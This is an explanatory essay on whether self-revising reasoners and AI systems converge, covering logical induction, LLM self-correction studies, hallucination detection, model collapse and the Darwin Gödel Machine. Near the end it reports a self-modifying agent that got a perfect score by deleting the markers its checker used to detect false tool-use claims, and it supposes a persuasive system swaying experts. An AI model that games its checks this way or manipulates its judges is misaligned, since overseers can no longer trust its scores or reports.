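Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this by sketching proofs that some agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. In the simplest case, an agent chooses a single plan that covers every situation it might face, and only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. Any plan that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer the self-modifying plan.

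Demski and colleagues don't find this satisfying, because the agent makes every decision at the start and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. They also consider an agent that decides one situation at a time, but their first proof for this agent requires what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Even a better proof would not guarantee convergence, since an ornithologist who always answers "not all black" and always approves of her own method also has no reason to change it.

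### A market in mathematical sentences

A reasoner who can't prove that her later conclusions will be true may still expect them to be accurate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a summary of the longer paper *Logical Induction* (2016), develops this idea for beliefs about mathematics. The reasoner in these papers assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities every day, while a theorem prover gradually lists the sentences that follow from a set of axioms.

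Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. On day $n$, anyone can buy or sell a share in a sentence $\phi$ for $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ dollars, and the share is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Each trader is a computer program that computes how many shares to buy or sell each day. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, and it must run in time polynomial in $n$.

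Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every possible world that agrees with the theorems proved so far and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". In each of these worlds, exactly one of $\phi$ and its negation is true, so one share of each is worth $1 in total. If their prices didn't approach a total of 1, a trader could make money from the difference. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a share paid out only once the theorem prover had proved its sentence, its price would measure how likely the sentence is to be provable. A sentence known to be unprovable would then be worthless, even if it were true.

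A trader **exploits** the market if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could gain. A computable reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

This criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose the price of $\phi$ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60 forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents. It would never hold more than one share, so its possible losses would be limited while its gains would grow without limit. The price of a provable sentence must also approach 1, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares for less than their guaranteed value once the proof appears.

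The reasoner finds such prices by balancing the traders' orders. Suppose one trader orders $10(0.7 - p)$ shares of $\phi$ at price $p$ and another orders $10(0.4 - p)$, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.55, the first buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5, so the reasoner can't lose money to them overall, whether or not $\phi$ is true. If traders want to buy even at a price of 1, the reasoner can set the price at 1, where buying never makes a profit.

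The logical induction algorithm does this for a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget and a fixed weight. The traders' combined profit is bounded and none can lose more than its budget, so none can gain without limit. Traders that predict badly run out of money and stop affecting the prices, much as forecasters with bad records lose their weight.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors learn to predict provable sentences before the theorem prover reaches them, whereas a reasoner that waited for the prover would get each one right only eventually. Suppose a fast program can list an endless series of provable sentences whose proofs become extremely long. A trader could buy the $n$th sentence on day $n$ and profit if its price stayed low, so the reasoner must learn to give it a probability close to 1 on that day, long before the proof appears. If no fast trader can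 find a pattern in some digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

### How far a logical inductor trusts itself

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later probabilities. Conditional on its giving $\phi$ a probability above 0.8 on a specified later day, the probability it gives $\phi$ on day $n$ is about 0.8 or more, with an error that disappears as $n$ grows. If this conditional probability were repeatedly lower, traders could profit by buying $\phi$ in combination with bets on the later probability.

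This is compatible with Löb's theorem because the reasoner only expects its later beliefs to be right about as often as their probabilities imply. It doesn't prove that they will be true. Similarly, it becomes confident that its axioms won't lead to a contradiction within any number of steps that a program can specify, but never certain that they won't lead to one at all. However, this self-trust only concerns later beliefs from the same algorithm, so it gives a reviser no assurance about a different algorithm she might adopt.

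A logical inductor is computable, so Putnam's diagonal construction can be adapted to its prices. Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 1/2". If the price is below 1/2, the sentence is true, and otherwise it is false, so the price is always on the wrong side of 1/2. The prices of these sentences approach 1/2. If they stayed near 0.4, traders would profit by buying, and if they stayed near 0.6, by selling. To exploit prices close to 1/2, traders would have to buy just below it and sell just above it, but they can't switch abruptly because their orders change continuously with the price.

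The reasoner thus avoids Putnam's conclusion partly because its guarantee is weaker. Putnam wanted a method that detects every computable pattern, while a logical inductor only has to prevent polynomial-time traders from exploiting it. These traders can't calculate Putnam's sequence, because that requires running the reasoner itself, which takes too long. The limits of the reasoner's prices meet a stronger standard. For a binary sequence that the axioms don't mention, they are at least a fixed fraction of the probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture. But no program can calculate these limits, so Putnam's argument doesn't apply to them.

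The criterion also guarantees very little about finite time. *Logical Induction* proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. The paper's algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds the prices by brute force.

Even a better algorithm wouldn't let us calculate, for every sentence, a day on which its price is within 0.1 of its limit. Suppose a program could do this. We could then write a second program that calculates this day for the sentence "this program prints 1", looks up the price on that day, and prints 1 if the price is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The second program stops, so the theorem prover will eventually establish what it printed. If it printed 1, the price approaches 1 but was below 1/2 on the calculated day. If it printed 0, the price approaches 0 but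 was at least 1/2 on that day. In both cases, the price was not within 0.1 of its limit, so the first program can't exist.

### Learning which choices pay

An agent with accurate beliefs about mathematics still needs a way to decide how to act, and it may never learn an option's reward if it never tries that option. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Every day, their agent estimates the reward it will get, chooses an option and sees only the reward for that option. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a minimum reward.

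The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher on average than its actual rewards in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to earn, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may dismiss the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

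For example, suppose that each day the agent can take 40 cents or open an envelope that contains $1 if the result of a long calculation is even and nothing if it is odd. Half of the results are even, and a fast program can predict which. A hypothesis that uses this program recommends the envelope on the even days and the 40 cents on the others, for an average of 70 cents a day. Its predictions are always correct, so the agent can never dismiss it and must eventually expect to earn at least that much. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must earn at least 70 cents a day in the long run.

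Like a logical inductor, this agent can behave badly for any finite length of time. It also learns by repeated testing, which works only if one bad choice doesn't ruin the later ones. If the agent can permanently replace its own method, doing so may leave it no chance to test anything else.

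## What AI systems would need for the guarantees to apply

Most convergence theorems assume that observations keep arriving from outside the reasoner, that one of the hypotheses she considers is true, and that the right answer doesn't change while she looks for it. Guarantees in the limit also assume that she has as much time as she needs. An AI system that revises its own reasoning may meet none of these conditions. For example, a chatbot that rereads its own answer receives no new observations.

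### Correcting answers with and without feedback

Users can ask a language model to check an answer it has just given. Researchers call this **intrinsic self-correction** if the model gets no outside feedback.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether this improves reasoning. They asked a model a question, told it to review its answer for problems, and then had it answer again with the review in its context. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 school maths problems at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. In a second condition, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the model's answer was correct, and GPT-4 reached 97.5%. Stopping at that point requires someone who already knows the answer, and it prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

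Those models are now old, but Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains why a second look can still hurt a good model. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it overturns. Revision then changes the model's accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

Suppose $r$ is 35% and $h$ is 5%. A model that starts with 60% of its answers right gains 11 percentage points, while one that starts with 95% right loses 3, because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. Zhang compared 29 openly available models on three tasks, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. In one of the largest gains, a small Llama model repaired 381 wrong answers to maths problems but overturned 44 of the 230 it had got right. The testing procedure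 differed between models, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking how well the models revise.

If $r$ and $h$ stay the same in every round, the share of right answers approaches $r/(r+h)$, which is 87.5% here, whatever the starting share. But no single answer ever settles, because the model overturns a right answer about once in every 20 rounds. To converge in the limit, the model would have to stop overturning right answers at some point, and repeating the same procedure doesn't make it stop.

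Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer just by looking at its previous answer, because that answer contains no new information. They gave the same tasks to people and to five models, most of them from 2024. One task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. When people reconsidered their guesses, their average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while every model's error rose. The request asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier guess, and this wording caused part of the increase in the models' error.

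On a four-option task about mathematical reasoning, the five models' answers after self-review were about as good as their first answers. When the researchers told them only whether each first answer was right, all five did better than with self-review, by between 1.1 and 7.4 percentage points. Much of this gain came from the models keeping answers that were already right. When GPT-4o was told that its answer was wrong, it chose the right option 33.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing among the other three.

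I think the argument about information doesn't hold in general. It holds for an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what she knows, but a reasoner with limited computing power can learn something by thinking longer, just as she can run a program to learn whether it stops.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found the largest gains on a task of this sort. They asked models to assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula came out true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one is easy. When the models reviewed their answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. On multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge,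 Haiku rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A chemist's AI assistant can check a logical formula by itself, but rethinking its first guess won't reveal how much weight tin gains when heated.

Models may also miss errors because of where the errors appear. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Tsui found that 14 models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from someone else. But every model tested in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) recovered from some errors that researchers had planted in its reasoning.

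Perfect feedback only helps a system that can act on it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write texts that met exact requirements, such as a set number of words that included certain phrases. After each draft, a program listed everything that was still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. On average, the models succeeded in 55.5% of cases. One model typically left the word count unchanged whether its draft was 20 words too short or 10 too long. Failed attempts often returned to an earlier draft, word for word. The strongest models almost always succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. However, counting words is much simpler than repairing an argument, and the feedback in this study was complete and always correct.

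Outside data can also enter before the system starts revising. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a program that learns to check answers by comparing them with reference solutions, then checks new answers without any. On the hardest problems in a science benchmark, it raised the success rate from 1.5% to 21.0%. The outside data came from the reference solutions, so there is less reason to trust the checker on questions unlike the ones it learned from.

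### What a detector of false outputs would need

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to tell if a language model makes false statements. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it, and they assume that the actual world is on a numbered list of possible worlds. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement is true in a given world on the list, and whether the model could produce that statement. The detector succeeds if it settles on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

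They prove this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the actual world in the limit from true statements alone. Gold posed this identification problem for languages, and it is often unsolvable.

One direction of the proof is simple. A detector that can identify the actual world checks the model's possible outputs one by one for a statement that is false there. For the other direction, suppose that a detector exists. For each world on the list, the learner treats the world's true statements as the outputs of some model and runs the detector on them. She then guesses the first world that contains every statement she has heard and that the detector doesn't flag for falsehoods. If an earlier world on the list lacks some true statement, she will eventually hear that statement and reject the world. If it contains all the true statements and some false ones, the detector will eventually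 flag it. The actual world passes both tests, so she settles on it.

Detection can fail for a chatbot that can produce every possible statement. Suppose the detector must allow for worlds with any finite number of true statements and for one where every statement is true. As in Gold's proof about texts, an adversary can hold back each new statement until the detector has again answered that the chatbot produces falsehoods. Every statement eventually appears and is therefore true, so the chatbot produces no falsehoods, yet the detector has wrongly answered infinitely many times that it does.

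Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their result with a different list, in which the $i$th world contains the multiples of $i$, and they claim that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a mistake, though it does not affect the theorem. The detector can calculate the greatest common divisor of all the numbers it has seen. If the true statements are the multiples of 6, the number 6 eventually appears, and from then on the greatest common divisor is 6. The detector has then identified the world and can check the model's outputs against it.

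Labelled errors change the result. Suppose the detector eventually receives every statement, true or false, with a correct label. It can answer "no falsehoods" until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model could produce, then answer "falsehoods" from then on. This method always converges to the correct answer, and it doesn't need the list of worlds. It is the ornithologist's bold method, with a false output in place of a white raven.

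The detector therefore shares the weakness of the bold method, since it can never certify that a model makes no false statements. The proof also assumes that the model's possible outputs stay fixed. If developers update the model every month, the detector's verdict on the old version may be wrong for the new one, and each update may come before the verdict has settled.

A more modest goal is to estimate how often the model is wrong. If people can correctly label a random sample of its answers, Hoeffding's bound applies, and 738 answers are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability. The estimate holds only for this version of the model and for questions drawn from the same source as the sample. This method doesn't work for questions that nobody can answer, because there are no correct labels to collect.

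### Training on a system's own outputs

Developers train language models on text, much of it from the internet, and more and more of that text comes from earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had produced. Rare content disappeared first. If a phrase was missing from one model's output, the next model couldn't learn it. The output became steadily worse, and the researchers called this decline **model collapse**.

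Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers usually add generated text to the existing data and don't throw the original away. They compared replacing and accumulating data in linear regression, where a learner fits a straight line, or its counterpart in more dimensions, to noisy measurements. Let $E$ be the expected error of the first fit, which uses only real data. In each later round, the learner labels new examples with her latest fit plus fresh noise. If she keeps only the newest examples, her expected error after $n$ rounds is

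$$nE,$$

which grows without bound. If she keeps all the examples from every round, it is never more than

$$\frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.64E.$$

The reason is easiest to see when she estimates a single number by averaging. With replacement, each new estimate is the previous one plus the average noise in the latest batch, so the variances add up. With accumulation, the $i$th batch is only $1/i$ of her data, so its noise moves the estimate $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much variance. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, so the total variance stays bounded.

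If her first estimate is typically off by 0.1, then after 100 rounds she is typically off by 1 with replacement and by less than 0.13 with accumulation. Accumulating data prevents collapse, but it doesn't bring her closer to the truth than she was at the start. With 100 batches of real measurements, she would typically be off by 0.01.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) examines what happens to guarantees in the limit when a system's outputs are added back to its data. It uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, where a generator sees strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. In the new version, an adversary may also show the generator any of the generator's earlier outputs, including wrong ones, as if they were examples from the language.

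If a single number of distinct examples is enough for every language considered possible, that number is still enough. If the number may depend on the language, the guarantee fails for some infinite lists of languages. A generator can still succeed in the limit for every countable collection, but not for some uncountable ones. The loss is greatest if the generator must name a whole language whose strings are all correct, because the guarantee can then fail even with finitely many languages.

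Racca and colleagues have the generator ignore any example that matches one of its earlier outputs, much as developers filter generated text out of their data. This rule alone could discard good evidence, because the generator may have produced a correct string before it appeared as a real example. They therefore also limit what the generator may output at the beginning. A developer who wants the same protection has to know which text her own systems generated.

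### Revising against a score

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, tests its changes instead. It starts with a program that uses a language model to solve coding tasks. In each round it picks a program from an archive, has that program rewrite its own code, and scores the new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic checks. Versions that still work go into the archive, including some with lower scores, because these may lead to better ones later. On one coding benchmark the best score rose from 20% to 50%, and on another from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model, the rule for choosing programs from the archive and the benchmark stayed the same.

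Each test supplies outside data, which a model that only rereads its own answer doesn't have. But choosing the best of many scores exaggerates the improvement. Suppose 80 equally good versions each solve half of such tasks on average. If each is tested on 200 tasks, the best will typically score 58% or 59% by luck. This is Playfair's problem with the specific gravities, and a fresh set of tasks solves it the same way. Luck could explain many of the smaller steps in a rise from 20% to 50%, though not the whole rise.

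A high score may also be unrelated to what the test was meant to measure. In one experiment with the same system, the researchers wanted to stop programs from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect such claims. More rounds wouldn't correct this kind of error, because it raises the score. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that the agent not rewrite its own tests, but an agent can also exploit gaps in a test without changing anything.

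Even a test with no gaps covers only finitely many cases. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so her sums don't show which rule she was following. In the same way, a model's score on a finite benchmark doesn't show that it has learned the intended rule. The models they trained on addition were almost perfect on sums of the lengths they had seen, but failed abruptly on longer ones. Six methods for improving this changed where the models failed but didn't eliminate the failure.

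As with the emeralds, a longer data sequence can solve this problem in the limit if the right rule is on the learner's list. Papazov and Flammarion prove that an algorithm can learn every polynomial-time computable function from inputs and correct outputs if every input eventually appears. The first sum with a number above 56 would refute quus, though not a version that departs from addition at a million, but a fixed benchmark never adds further sums. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, with a model tested on a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases".

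Automated research faces the same difficulty, to a degree that depends on the task. An agent trying to make a program run faster can measure the result after every change, but one trying to find an important question and answer it well depends on people to judge the work. Their judgments arrive slowly, and reviewers may disagree. A system that learns from such judgments could at best converge on what its reviewers approve of. A faster system also wouldn't get feedback any sooner, since even one that rewrote its own code a thousand times a day could have to wait years for the results of a clinical trial.

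### What could count as data for a philosophical question?

No one can take measurements to find out what knowledge is or whether it is ever right to break a promise. To correct its own answers to such questions, an AI system would need something else to serve as the data sequence.

One candidate is people's intuitive judgments about cases. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and justified, yet most people would say she doesn't know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used cases with this structure against the definition, and most philosophers gave it up. A single case was enough to contradict the definition, just as one white raven contradicts the claim that all ravens are black. One could also describe further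 cases without limit.

An intuition is evidence about knowledge only if people's judgments are generally right, whereas a raven is white whatever anyone thinks. If people all share a mistake, more cases will only repeat it, just as taking more grain from the top of the hold repeats the error of sampling only there. People may also come to judge cases differently because they have accepted a theory, and then the data are no longer independent of the hypothesis they are supposed to test.

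The second problem is worse for an AI system. Its judgments come largely from texts that people wrote, so when it consults itself about a thousand new cases, it mostly samples the same source again. If people form their opinions by talking to AI systems, their judgments will partly repeat the systems' earlier outputs, as in the problem that Racca and colleagues studied.

The case for judgments is strongest if the question is only how people use a word. On Kripke's account, correct use depends on a community that keeps correcting its members, so a system that kept receiving such corrections would have the right kind of data. This argument is much less convincing for the question about promises, because a whole community can approve of something wrong.

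Proofs are more reliable, since a computer can check a formal proof without relying on anyone's judgment. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. But the proof doesn't determine which condition to give up, just as a failed prediction doesn't determine which assumption was false. A system that searched for proofs could keep discovering which combinations of views are inconsistent. It would still need other evidence to choose among the consistent ones, and a proof can't support its own axioms.

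Expert agreement is another possibility. Experts have heard the main objections to their views, so if they independently reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence for it. Anyone can measure their agreement by asking them. However, experts agree little on many central questions. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 52% accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and about 32% towards the view that it is not. These shares may never settle, and even a stable majority could reflect who becomes a philosopher or whom philosophers hire.

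Even if the experts came to agree, a system that learned to predict their verdicts would converge on what they will say, which is the truth only if one accepts something like Peirce's definition of truth as what inquiry would settle on. A persuasive system could also change their verdicts by convincing them of its current answer, and its record of correct predictions would then look the same whether that answer was right or wrong.
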